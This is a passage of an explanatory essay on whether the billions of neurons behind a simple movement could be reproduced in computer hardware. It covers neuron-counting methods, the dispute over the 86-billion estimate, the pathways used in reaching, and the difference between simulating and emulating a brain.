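# Whether the Billions of Neurons Behind a Simple Movement Can Be Reproduced in Computer Hardware

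## The claim and the terms needed to assess it

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the nerve cells that receive signals from other cells and send out their own. A deliberate movement as simple as bringing a hand to the forehead involves neurons in several regions of the brain, signals that run down the spinal cord, and muscles that contract in the right order to lift the arm. To convey this complexity, people sometimes say that about ten billion neurons must work together to produce even a simple movement.

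The claim that billions of neurons lie behind a simple movement is, by itself, about biology. People also use it as a premise about machines, in two forms that lead to nearly opposite conclusions.

### Two arguments from one number

Call the skeptical form the scale argument. It has three steps:

1. Even a simple movement takes about ten billion neurons working together.
2. No computer can run that many neuron-like units at once, with all the connections between them.
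3. So no computer can match the brain, even at something as trivial as lifting a hand.

The comparison behind the claim is about as old as the electronic computer. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture given in September 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann estimated that the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) has around 10<sup>10</sup> (ten billion) neurons. Computers of the time had a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of comparable parts, so the nervous system had several hundred thousand to several million times as many. Von Neumann remarked that nobody had any experience with systems of such complexity. His remark concerned the machines of 1948, however, and a gap in size at that time does not establish a limit on what engineers can build.

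Other writers' doubts that computers match brains don't depend on a neuron count, so they would stand even if the figure of ten billion were wrong. Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?*, written soon after a program beat human masters at Go, listed reaching for a cup of tea and moving it smoothly to the lips among the things people did better than computers. A 2025 paper, *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, argues that devices could replicate humans only with new kinds of computing, because the theories behind neuroscience and artificial intelligence have diverged.

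The number can be traced back to estimates for the whole brain. Warren McCulloch, who in 1943 helped write the first mathematical account of neurons as logic devices, described the brain as a logical machine with "some ten billion relays", each a living cell. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* still gives the brain's total as ten billion. It is unclear how a total for the brain became a figure for one movement. A mistake in retelling could explain it, but that is a guess.

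The other form of the claim is the copy argument. Its premise is that whatever a brain does, it does because of how its neurons connect and act on one another. If engineers built hardware with as many units, joined in the same way, it should do everything the brain does. Brains are conscious, so the machine would be conscious too.

Parts of this argument have serious backers. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that the company Eon Systems wants to copy brains neuron by neuron and run the copies, starting with the fruit fly, and hopes to reach human scale. In Scientific American's *Can You Live Forever?* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers said there is "no difference in principle between neurons and silicon" and saw no reason why an uploaded brain could not be conscious.

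Others would accept the conclusion only for certain machines. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Communications of the ACM that a supercomputer would not be conscious even if it simulated the brain in every biological detail. He did not rule out consciousness in neuromorphic hardware, chips whose physical circuits, not just their software, work like networks of neurons. "Building the same structure in hardware" can therefore mean running a program on an ordinary computer or building a machine whose physical wiring resembles the brain's, and someone who accepts the copy argument for one may reject it for the other.

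The two arguments conflict because the copy argument requires a machine that can run so many neurons, which is impossible if the scale argument is right. The number also matters more to the scale argument. If the true figure for a movement were fifty million, the scale argument would lose most of its force, but the change would barely affect the copy argument, which requires a copy of the whole structure, whatever its size.

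### Four separate questions

Both arguments run together questions that call for different kinds of evidence:

1. How many neurons take part in a simple movement?
2. Can anyone run a structure of that size in hardware?
3. Does consciousness require such a structure?
4. Would such a structure be enough for consciousness?

The number of neurons that take part in a movement depends on what "take part" means. It could cover every neuron whose activity changes while the arm is moving, or only the neurons the arm needs to move properly. Popular accounts by specialists tend to put the number in the millions. *An ultra-detailed map of the brain region that controls movement* (Allen Institute, 2021) gives "millions of different neurons" for bringing a hand to the forehead. In *The Movement Orchestra*, Arber (2026) also writes of millions, but adds that essentially the whole brain helps to control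 movement. The whole brain has far more than millions of neurons, so the two statements are compatible only if "helps" is meant loosely.

Engineers cannot determine whether a machine can run the structure until somebody specifies how much of each neuron it must reproduce. Size and detail are separate requirements, and a machine may meet one without the other. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues note in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that researchers have already run simulations approaching the size of the human brain, with simplified neurons.

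The remaining two questions, which people often confuse, are whether consciousness requires billions of neurons and whether reproducing them would be enough to produce it. A fire needs oxygen, but oxygen alone does not start one. Similarly, consciousness might require billions of neurons and also something more, such as a living body or a particular physical substance. It is also possible that a faithful copy of a human brain would be conscious even though consciousness does not require billions of neurons. Showing that one structure is enough therefore does not show whether a smaller or different one would be.

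Even if we accept its number, the scale argument has to show that a machine needs as many parts as the brain to do what the brain does. The copy argument has to show that a copy engineers can run is also conscious, and no count of neurons can show that.

### Neurons and the path of a movement

A neuron has branches, called dendrites, that take in signals, and a fiber, called an axon, that carries signals away. Some axons are tiny, while others stretch from the base of the spinal cord to the big toe, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*. When incoming signals excite a neuron enough, it "fires", sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down its axon.

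At the far end of the axon, the spike triggers the release of molecules called neurotransmitters, which act on the next cell at a junction called a synapse. Some synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and others make it less likely. At some junctions, an electrical current passes directly from cell to cell without any neurotransmitter. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine. That is more than a thousand for each of its 86 billion neurons, so a machine that copies a brain has to track far more connections than cells.

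A spike either happens or does not, but a neuron's firing rate, the number of spikes it produces per second, can vary by degrees. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a neuron in maggots that responds when the body stretches. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires faster the further the body stretches, so its firing rate shows how much the body has stretched as well as whether it has. Firing rates also help researchers work out which neurons are involved in which movement. In the mouse experiments that Arber describes, some neurons fire rapidly only while the animal runs, and others only while it chews. Neurons that are quiet during a run still spike occasionally, which is one reason it is harder to count the neurons involved in running than to count all the neurons.

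Arber illustrates the route from brain to muscle with a pedestrian waiting at a red light. The light turns green, and information from the eyes eventually reaches the motor cortex. The cortex is the outer layer of the brain, and the motor cortex is the part that plans movements and issues instructions for them. The instructions pass down to the brainstem, at the base of the brain, where other neurons turn a general command to walk into a pattern of which muscles to contract and when. Signals then travel into the spinal cord, the bundle of nerve tissue that runs down inside the backbone. Motor neurons there connect to muscles in the legs, and also in the arms, torso and neck, and make them contract. The spinal cord also controls reflexes.

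The cerebellum, which lies at the back of the brain beneath the cortex, tunes movements. Damage to it impairs fine control and the learning of new movements, according to *The neurophysiology of movement*. The cerebellum is small, but it holds most of the brain's neurons, packed closely together. Any count of the neurons behind a movement will therefore depend heavily on how much of the cerebellum it includes.

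Describing movement as a series of commands sent from the cortex to the muscles is a simplification. WashU's *An overlooked brain system helps you grab a coffee* explains that reaching for a cup involves planning a path to it, controlling dozens of muscles and correcting the movement with feedback from the eyes and fingers. The article adds that textbooks may be wrong to show the motor cortex as devoted to movement alone, and that reaching also activates parts of the brain involved in planning and emotion.

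### Simulation and emulation

A machine can reproduce what a brain does without reproducing how the brain does it. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), their roadmap for copying brains, and Zanichelli and colleagues use their definitions. A simulation matches the outputs of the original system when given the same inputs and starting conditions, though its inner workings may be entirely different. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the internal causes and effects that produced them in the original, down to a stated level of detail.

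Their example is a large language model, a program that learns the statistical patterns of text, trained on one person's diary. The model may learn to imitate the writer's style and opinions so well that friends could not tell the difference. It is a simulation of the writer. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain whatever trace the event had left there, and would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

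The model fails here because it learned only from a diary. A diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have written the same pages, so training on the pages alone cannot identify the right one. More fluent prose would not fix this, because the model would still lack the state of the brain that wrote the diary.

The phrase "down to some stated level of detail" is an important part of the definition because one emulation might reproduce each neuron's spikes but ignore the chemistry inside the cell, while another might include both. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models along seven dimensions, including the accuracy of the connections, the share of the brain's neurons included, the variety of cell types, and whether connections change with experience as they do in a living brain. They set a minimum that a model must reach to count as an emulation,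 and they reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 percent of the original's neurons. An emulation's accuracy depends on how closely its predictions fit measurements from the real brain, so a model could have the right kind of parts to meet the minimum and still get the behavior wrong.

Researchers also use "simulation" for any computer run of model neurons, whatever its purpose, so a "human-scale simulation" may be a supercomputer test that isn't based on any particular person's brain.

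The distinction between simulation and emulation affects what "match" means in the scale argument. If matching the brain means producing the same movement, a simulation is enough, and it need not contain anything that resembles a neuron. The copy argument requires a detailed emulation. To build one, engineers would need a connectome, which is a map of the connections between neurons at the level of single synapses, and much other information about how the cells behave. *Building Brains on a Computer*, published by Asimov Press, predicts that the first human brain will run on a computer within a few decades, but acknowledges that nobody yet understands how the firing of neurons relates to consciousness. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their assessment.

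### Consciousness and functionalism

Consciousness here means subjective experience, so a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Feeling cold, feeling angry and seeing colors are examples from the Santa Fe Institute's summary of a lecture by Koch. Intelligence is different because it concerns what a system can do, and a machine might in principle do a great deal without feeling anything.

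Some scientists use "consciousness" to mean abilities that an experimenter can test. *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017) divides it into two kinds of information processing. The first makes selected information available throughout the brain, so that a person can act on it and report it. The second monitors the person's own processing, which yields a sense of being certain or mistaken. A machine could plausibly have both abilities, and people would still disagree about whether it felt anything.

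Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on how a system's parts interact, not on what the parts are made of. A functionalist would say that pain is any state that plays a particular role, which includes arising from injury and driving the animal to avoid more of it, and that a state in silicon could play that role as well as one in living tissue. Functionalists can still disagree about how much of the brain's detail a machine must reproduce. Some may think it has to reproduce the interactions of individual neurons, while others may think a much coarser likeness is enough.

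## How many neurons the human nervous system has

Researchers estimate the number of neurons in a human brain by counting the cells in a small sample and multiplying, so the total depends on how well the sample represents the rest of the brain. The usual modern estimate is 86 billion. The neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published the method behind it in 2005, and their group later applied it to four brains.

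### Counting in slices and counting in suspension

Most earlier counts came from looking at slices of brain under a microscope. In the modern version, stereology, a researcher places small three-dimensional frames at sampling points throughout the slices and counts the cells inside each frame. The researcher then multiplies the density of cells in the frames by the volume of the whole structure to get the total. Many researchers still regard stereology as the gold standard, according to *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*.

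Stereology works best where cells are spread evenly. In BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?* (2018), Herculano-Houzel notes that the density of neurons in the brain can change from one millimeter to the next. She compares using stereology on a whole brain to running an opinion poll without knowing where people live, which gives a result, but perhaps not a good one.

The 2005 method, the isotropic fractionator, gets around this unevenness by destroying it. "Isotropic" here means uniform throughout. The researcher turns the tissue into a liquid in which the nuclei of the cells float freely, then counts nuclei instead of whole cells. Herculano-Houzel (2014), in *The Isotropic Fractionator*, sets out the procedure, which comes down to six steps:

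1. Treat the brain with a fixative, which toughens the nuclei so that they survive grinding, and cut it into regions.
2. Grind each piece in a detergent solution. The detergent dissolves the outer membranes of the cells but leaves the nuclei whole.
3. Add a dye that binds to DNA and glows blue under ultraviolet light. Top the liquid up to a known volume and turn the tube over until the nuclei are evenly spread.
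4. Count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope, and multiply the average up to the full volume.
5. Add an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most types of neuron but not in other cells. Check at least 500 nuclei to see what share of them carry it.
6. Multiply the total number of nuclei by that share.

Suppose samples of 0.0001 milliliters contain 80 nuclei on average, or 800,000 nuclei per milliliter. If the piece of brain produced a liter of liquid, it contained 800 million cells, and if 60 percent of the nuclei carry NeuN, 480 million of those cells were neurons.

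The calculation assumes that every cell has exactly one nucleus. Repeated estimates for the same structure usually differ by less than 10 percent, and Herculano-Houzel cites two independent groups that compared the method with stereology and got similar results. Close agreement between samples from one tube shows that the mixing and counting went well, but it doesn't rule out an earlier mistake, such as a cut in the wrong place when the researcher separated two regions.

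The method has two other drawbacks. Grinding destroys information about where each neuron was and what it connected to, so the count contributes nothing to a connectome. The antibody also misses some types of neuron, including several in the circuits that tune movement. Among these are the Purkinje cells, which carry signals out of the cerebellum's outer layer, and the cells of the inferior olive, a part of the brainstem that sends signals into the cerebellum. Leaving them out barely changes the total because they are few compared with the cerebellum's tens of billions of small neurons, but a movement may depend on them far more than their number suggests.

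### The count of 2009

*Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009) used the method to count the cells in the brains of four men aged 50, 51, 54 and 71. The men had died of causes unrelated to the nervous system and had shown no cognitive impairment. Each count took four to six weeks. The brains had an average of 86.1 billion neurons and about 85 billion other cells.

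| Region | Share of brain mass | Neurons, in billions (average ± standard deviation) | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 10% | 69.0 ± 6.7 | 80% |
| Cerebral cortex, with the white matter beneath it | 82% | 16.3 ± 2.2 | 19% |
| Remaining regions | 8% | 0.7 | under 1% |
| Whole brain | 100% | 86.1 ± 8.1 | 100% |

Four out of five neurons are therefore in the cerebellum, which also matters for whether consciousness depends on the number of neurons. By these figures, a gram of cerebellum holds about 450 million neurons, while a gram of cortex and white matter holds about 13 million. Because neuron density differs thirtyfold between these neighboring structures, a sample from one part of the brain can be badly misleading about another.

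The figure for the remaining regions is the least complete. It leaves out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because the autopsies had cut through it at different levels. It also leaves out the neurons of the inferior olive that the antibody misses. Neither gap is likely to change the total much. The remaining regions, without the medulla, contained only 8.4 billion cells of any kind, so even if all of them were neurons, the brain's total would rise by less than 8 billion.

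### How uncertain the average is

The ± 8.1 billion that Azevedo and colleagues report is a standard deviation, which measures how much the four brains differed from one another, not the margin of error on the average. The uncertainty of the average has to be calculated separately, which the mathematician Alain Goriely (2024) did in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, a critique in the journal *Brain*.

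The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of brains: 8.1 / √4, or about 4.1 billion. Goriely multiplies this by 3.182 to get the margin for a 95 percent interval, about 13 billion. The multiplier would be close to 2 for a large sample, but it is larger here because four brains give only a rough idea of how much brains vary. The average for men could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion.

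That interval is for the average, and individual men vary more. Under the same assumption that neuron numbers follow a bell curve, the 95 percent range for another man's brain would be about 57 to 115 billion.

Even these ranges may be too narrow. Azevedo and colleagues explain that they included the 71-year-old because his brain had a similar number of cells to the others, and slightly more neurons. Choosing a brain because its count agrees with the rest makes the sample look more uniform than if they had chosen the brains beforehand, and with only four brains the effect could be large.

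### The dispute between Goriely and Lent

Goriely found only one other study that had counted the neurons in whole human brains. Lent's group published it in 2013 and used the same method. The five brains, from women aged 71 to 84 without cognitive impairment, had between 62 and 72 billion neurons, with an average of 67 billion. The 95 percent interval for that average is about 61 to 73 billion, which barely touches the men's interval.

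The men's and women's counts don't overlap either. The lowest for a man was 78.8 billion and the highest for a woman was 72.1 billion. If all nine brains had come from a single population, every man's count would exceed every woman's only once in 126 times. The difference is probably not due to chance. Goriely considers several explanations but finds none that works.

Brain size might explain the difference between the men's and women's neuron counts, but the data from the five women don't support correcting for it. The men's brains weighed 1,509 grams on average and the women's 1,291. Scaling the women's average neuron count up in proportion would bring it to about 79 billion, closing most of the gap with the men's. But among the women, heavier brains did not have more neurons. The lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion, while the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. Five brains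 are too few to rule out a link between weight and neuron number.

Age and sex look like weaker explanations, at least for the cerebellum. Oliveira-Pinto, Andrade-Moraes and colleagues (2016), in *Do age and sex impact on the absolute cell numbers*, used the isotropic fractionator on 31 cerebella from men and women aged 25 to 92. They found no difference between the sexes and no loss of neurons with age. Men did have more neurons than women in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, but the difference, 525 million against 347 million, is tiny compared with a gap of 19 billion.

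The gap is too large to come from the cortex alone. The men had only about 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum, so even if the women had none there, part of the gap would still have to be in the cerebellum, where neither age nor sex seems to affect the number of neurons. The remaining explanations are brain size, chance differences between individuals, and some difference in how the two teams prepared or counted the tissue. Goriely also raises the last possibility, noting that dissection, dehydration and the time since death can vary between experiments. A difference in procedure seems the hardest to rule out without having the same people count more brains.

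Lent (2025) replied in the same journal with *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defending the figure as an improvement on the traditional 100 billion. Lent answers the complaint about sample size by stressing the difficulty of studying human brains after death. Lent also recommends caution in using estimates of neuron numbers, so the reply is closer to Goriely's position than its title suggests.

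Christopher von Bartheld, another specialist in cell counting, also responded. He conceded that it would be absurd to claim that every human brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, according to *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), a Darwinian Conservatism blog post that summarizes the exchange. Brains differ with age, sex, size and life history, but rough estimates and ranges are still useful.

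Goriely is right about the precision. The sample is small because brains are hard to obtain, but that doesn't narrow the interval. It is also unclear why the men's average should represent "the human brain". The plain average of all nine brains is about 76 billion, and weighting men and women equally gives almost the same result. BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological quantities, lists 86.1 billion with its standard deviation but omits that the figure comes from four brains, all male.

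The number is still roughly right, however. All nine brains had between 62 and 95 billion neurons. Azevedo and colleagues point out that slice counts of the cortex and cerebellum, made with a different method on different brains, imply a total between about 75 and 125 billion. Engineers who planned a machine for 86 billion neurons might need to adjust its size by a quarter or a third, but not by a factor of ten. Even the smallest of the nine counts is more than six times the ten billion that supposedly produce a simple movement.

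### The spinal cord

The neurons behind a movement of the arms or legs include some in the spinal cord, but the whole cord adds very little to the total. *Brain death criterion and organ donation*, a German review, puts the cord's count at about 100 million neurons, with a range of 20 to 200 million. The cord consists mostly of nerve fibers, many of them axons of cells elsewhere.

Even at the top of that range, the spinal cord would hold only about 0.2 percent as many neurons as the brain. The standard deviation among the four men's brains was forty times larger than the spinal cord's neuron count. Motor neurons are only some of the cells in the cord, so the last stage of a movement uses a very small share of the nervous system's neurons, however many take part in earlier stages.

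### Where the round numbers came from

Before 2009, most neuroscientists believed the human brain had 100 billion neurons. Von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016), in *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells*, write that this belief lasted for half a century. Goriely dates the start of the consensus later, to about 1991. Earlier published estimates ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981.

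The figure of about 100 billion neurons seems to have had no experiment behind it. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes an informal 2007 survey of senior neuroscientists, most of whom thought the figure was settled, though none could name an original source. In IBE-UNESCO's *How many neurons do we have*, a neuroscientist who had titled a textbook *One Hundred Billion Neurons* recalls that a postdoctoral researcher in the lab then asked what the evidence was. A search of the literature found no sound evidence.

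A better estimate already existed. In 1988, as Herculano-Houzel notes, the researchers Williams and Herrup added up published counts for separate parts of the brain and reached about 85 billion neurons. They had 70 billion for the cerebellum, 12 to 15 billion for the telencephalon (the cortex and some structures beneath it) and under a billion for the brainstem. Their total is very close to the 2009 result, but it depended on which counts they used. With later slice counts of 21 to 26 billion for the cortex and 101 billion for the cerebellum, it would have exceeded 120 billion.

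So specialists can repeat a round number for decades without a measurement behind it, and the same may have happened with the claim that a simple movement involves ten billion neurons. That figure has not been traced to a source, but it could have come from at least two places, neither related to movement.

The figure of ten billion neurons could have come from either of two sources. One is the whole-brain total that von Neumann and McCulloch used, which was roughly an eighth of the actual number. The other is an estimate for the cortex alone. Azevedo and colleagues list earlier cortical estimates of 3, 7, 14, 19 to 23, and 21 to 26 billion neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, compares three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each study some people had about twice as many cortical neurons as others. Ten billion is therefore a low but defensible figure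 for a human cortex. Someone who thinks of the cortex as the part of the brain that does the work could easily turn "the cortex has ten billion neurons" into "ten billion neurons work together".

Either way, the figure would be the total number of neurons. Researchers counted them in dead tissue, which cannot show how many are active when somebody lifts a hand.

If a simple movement does use ten billion neurons, most of them are probably in the cerebellum, where ten billion is about one neuron in seven. The rest of the brain has only about 17 billion neurons, so a movement that used ten billion of them would have to involve more than half, including large parts of the cortex that deal with vision, hearing and language.

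## How many neurons a simple movement uses, and how many it needs

Reaching for a cup uses the cerebellum, which has tens of billions of neurons, but only tens of thousands of motor neurons make the arm's muscles contract.

### One reach for a cup

Suppose a cup appears in front of someone who is waiting to pick it up. Each eye sends signals along about a million axons, and the first signals reach the visual cortex within about 50 to 70 milliseconds. Areas of the cortex between the visual and motor regions then compute where the cup is relative to the hand. Neurons in the motor cortex typically begin to change their firing rates 100 to 150 milliseconds before the arm moves, and the arm usually starts to move 200 to 300 milliseconds after the cup appears.

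The basal ganglia, structures deep beneath the cortex, influence whether the movement goes ahead and how vigorous it is. Their largest part, the striatum, has roughly 100 million neurons on each side of the brain and receives signals from most of the cortex. Far fewer neurons, probably under a million on each side, carry the output. They fire steadily, at dozens of spikes per second, and inhibit the regions they connect to. When some of them pause, the movement can proceed. In monkeys, many of these output neurons change their firing only after the motor cortex becomes active, so the basal ganglia may regulate a reach more than they trigger it.

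About a million axons on each side run from the cortex down toward the spinal cord. Signals travel this route quickly enough that a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes a hand muscle twitch about 20 milliseconds later. Some of these axons end directly on motor neurons, but most end on other neurons in the cord, which coordinate the muscles. When those neurons excite the triceps, which straightens the elbow, they also inhibit the biceps, which bends it. Separate pathways from the brainstem control posture. Stretching out an arm shifts the body's weight forward, and muscles in the legs and trunk compensate by tightening just before the arm moves.

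The last stage involves the fewest cells. In 2017 Gesslbauer and colleagues counted the axons in the nerves of human arms and found at least 350,000, of which only about a tenth ran to muscles. Most of the others carry sensation back. The brain can move the arm only through these roughly 35,000 motor neurons.

A motor neuron and the muscle fibers it controls make up a motor unit. Feinstein and colleagues estimated in 1955 that a small muscle between the thumb and index finger has about 120 motor units with some 340 fibers each, and that one of the calf muscles has about 580 units with more than 1,900 fibers each. Muscles for fine work have small units so that each additional unit adds only a little force.

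Motor units join a contraction in order from smallest to largest, a rule the physiologist Elwood Henneman worked out in cats in the 1950s and 1960s. Ohm's law, V = IR, explains why. A small neuron has less membrane for current to leak through, so its resistance (R) is higher, and the same incoming current (I) changes its voltage (V) more. Suppose a motor neuron fires when its voltage rises by 15 millivolts. A current of 5 nanoamperes raises the voltage of a small neuron with a resistance of 4 megohms by 20 millivolts, so it fires. The same current raises the voltage of a large neuron with a resistance of 1 megohm by only 5 millivolts, so it doesn't fire until the current triples.

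Small motor neurons control few fibers, which produce little force but tire slowly. Lifting a nearly empty coffee cup therefore uses mainly small motor neurons, while lifting a full one also uses some larger ones. The number of neurons in the movement depends on how full the cup is, even at this last stage, where they are easiest to count.

Corrections begin before the hand reaches the cup. Sensors in a stretched arm muscle can trigger a reflex through the spinal cord in 25 to 50 milliseconds, and a more flexible response that involves the cortex follows at 50 to 100 milliseconds. Visual corrections take at least 100 milliseconds and often longer. When the fingers touch the cup, some of the roughly 17,000 touch-sensitive nerve fibers in the hand fire. If the cup slips, the grip tightens about 70 milliseconds later.

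These delays are long for a moving arm. A hand traveling at one meter per second covers 10 centimeters in 100 milliseconds, more than the width of most cups, so a brain that relied on feedback alone would always be guiding the hand by where it used to be. The cerebellum helps by using the commands already on their way to the muscles to predict where the hand will be, and it adjusts its predictions when they are wrong. People with a damaged cerebellum can still reach, but they tend to overshoot, and their hand may shake as it approaches the target.

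### Active, responsive or necessary

A neuron could be said to take part in this reach if it is active while the arm moves, if it changes its activity because of the movement, or if the movement depends on it. These definitions give such different counts that a figure given without one is close to useless.

Simple arithmetic shows that billions of neurons are active during the reach. If neurons fired at random at an average rate of λ spikes per second, the share that fired at least once in T seconds would be 1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>. For a reach lasting one second, an average rate of one spike per second would mean that 63 percent of neurons fired, or 54 billion of the brain's 86 billion. At one spike every ten seconds, 9.5 percent would fire, or about 8 billion. An average rate of only about one spike every eight seconds would be enough for ten billion neurons to fire.

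Real neurons differ greatly in how often they fire, which somewhat lowers the share that fire in a given second, because busy neurons produce many of the spikes. But the average firing rate is unlikely to be low enough to bring the count below the billions. In 2003, Peter Lennie calculated from the energy available to the human cortex that its neurons can sustain an average of about 0.16 spikes per second. At that rate, more than 2 billion neurons in the cortex alone would fire in a second, even in a person sitting still. The claim that ten billion neurons are active during a simple movement may well be true, but it would be about as true of a second of daydreaming.

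A more interesting count is of the neurons whose activity changes because of the movement. The broadest evidence comes from *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature. It pooled the International Brain Laboratory's recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories that all ran the same experiment. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to bring it to the center by turning a small wheel with its front paws. The mouse got a drop of water if it turned the wheel correctly, and a burst of noise and a short wait if it didn't.

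The researchers inserted thin probes with many electrodes into the brain 699 times, covering 279 areas. Software sorted the recorded spikes into 621,733 units. Many of these mix the spikes of several neighboring cells, and strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons. The main analyses used 62,857 of them, from the 201 areas with enough cells.

Some signals appeared in many more neurons than others. Only 0.5 percent of neurons distinguished a pattern on the left from one on the right in the first tenth of a second after it appeared. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, 4 percent of neurons had firing rates that depended on which way the mouse was about to turn it, after the researchers allowed for what was on the screen. Signals about movement itself were much more widespread. Meshulam and colleagues could work out the wheel's speed from the neurons in 163 of the 201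 areas, or 81 percent. When they compared spikes with video of the nose, paws, pupils and tongue, they found that more than half of the neurons in most areas tracked at least one of these.

That does not mean that half the brain turns the wheel, because a neuron's activity can change with a movement for several reasons. The neuron may help plan the movement, receive a copy of the command, or respond to what the paws feel and the eyes see as a result. The animal may also simply be more alert when it moves. The 4 percent of neurons that changed before the wheel moved are better evidence of control, since they could not have been responding to the turn. Some of them, though, may have been receiving signals from other neurons that had already determined the choice. An area passes the wheel-speed test if only a few of its neurons carry the information, so the share of neurons that carry it could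 be much smaller than the 81 percent of areas that passed.

The number of neurons found to change their activity during a movement also depends partly on how long the experiment runs and where the researcher sets the threshold for counting a change. With enough repetitions, a statistical test will detect very small changes, so a longer experiment will tend to find more responsive neurons in the same brain.

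Applied to the human brain, 4 percent would be 3.4 billion neurons and half would be 43 billion. These extrapolations are crude, both because people differ from mice and because most human neurons are the cerebellum's tiny granule cells, which are hard to pick out with probes of this kind. Imaging gives a better view of them, and in 2017 Giovannucci and colleagues found widespread responses among granule cells in mice that were learning a movement. If the same is true of people, probably billions of neurons change their activity during a reach. Ten billion is a reasonable guess, but so is three billion or thirty billion.

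A mouse can't use billions of neurons for a movement, because its whole brain has only about 70 million. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) open *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* by stating that the brain orchestrates billions of neurons to drive behavior, but that figure comes from larger brains, and their experiment was on mice. They recorded from 3,072 electrode sites at once while the mice made sequences of licks aimed at a target, and decoded the movements from more than 20 brain regions. This is good evidence that movement signals are widespread in the brain.

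The last meaning, neurons that the movement depends on, requires a different kind of experiment, in which researchers remove or silence cells and see what the animal can still do. In *Movement Initiation Signals in Mouse Whisker Motor Cortex*, Sreenivasan, Esmaeili and colleagues (2016) used optogenetics, a technique that uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off. When they switched off the whisker area of a mouse's motor cortex, the mouse was less likely to start whisking, the rhythmic sweeping with which rodents feel their surroundings. Stimulating the same area made whisking begin, so the area helps start the movement.

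Meshulam and colleagues point out that researchers have sometimes silenced other areas with clear decision signals and seen little change in behavior. Recovery also makes it harder to tell which neurons a movement needs. In 1968 Lawrence and Kuypers cut the direct pathway from cortex to spinal cord on both sides in monkeys. The animals regained the ability to climb and reach for food, but not to move their fingers independently. A monkey that has had time to recover therefore needs that pathway to pick up a small object neatly, but not to reach for it.

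When many neurons do similar work, a person might still be able to reach after losing any one of a thousand neurons, but not after losing all thousand. The count of individually necessary neurons would then be zero. A more useful number is the size of the smallest group that could produce the movement by itself, but nobody has measured it for a human reach.

Reaching in general does not require ten billion neurons, however. A rhesus macaque's whole brain has about 6.4 billion, and macaques reach for objects and grasp them with hands much like ours. People born without a cerebellum, which normally contains most of the brain's neurons, can also reach, though clumsily. An adult human brain might have come to rely on more neurons than a macaque has, even though reaching for a cup does not require them.

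A plausible guess for the minimum number of neurons a simple movement needs is millions or tens of millions. The motor neurons contribute tens of thousands at most, and the pathway from the cortex perhaps a million. The cells that shape the commands in the cortex, brainstem and cerebellum must add to that. This estimate is in line with the "millions" that Arber and the Allen Institute give.

### How few neurons can move a body, or predict a movement

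Stimulating a single neuron can be enough to set off a movement. Michael Brecht and colleagues (2004) placed an electrode in individual cells in the whisker region of a rat's motor cortex and made each cell fire a train of spikes. In many cases, the whiskers moved slightly.

To move the whiskers, the cell's spikes had to pass through other neurons and finally to the motor neurons of the face, all of which were working. *Temporal dynamics between the whisker sensorimotor cortex and the olivocerebellar module*, a 2026 study of awake mice, gives an idea of how long this takes. After electrical stimulation of the whisker motor cortex, which activates many cells at once, the whiskers began to move in about 24 milliseconds. Stimulating the neighboring region that receives sensations from the whiskers also moved them, but only after about 52 milliseconds. The motor cortex has the faster route to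 the muscles, and a cell there can activate much of that route.

Some neurons in the region would work better than others. Shibata, Tanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Projection Patterns of Corticofugal Neurons Associated with Vibrissa Movement*, traced where individual cells in the rat's motor cortex sent their axons. Cells with axons to the brainstem fired mainly during large whisker movements, while cells that connected to the other half of the cortex fired most during small movements or when the rat was quiet. A count of neurons in the whisker motor cortex would include both groups.

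Other research suggests that many neurons in the motor cortex change their firing during a reach, but in only a few ways. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* notes that most neurons in the motor areas change their firing when an animal prepares and makes a limb movement. If a researcher records 100 of these neurons, their firing rates at any moment define a point in a space with 100 dimensions, and the point traces a path during a reach. Because many of the neurons rise and fall together, the path stays close to a much smaller set of dimensions, whereas it could pass through all 100 if the neurons varied independently.

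Mark Churchland and colleagues (2012) recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys as they reached, reduced the activity to a handful of dimensions and found that the path tended to rotate. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, a critique from 2019, gives the model behind this result as

dX/dt = MX,

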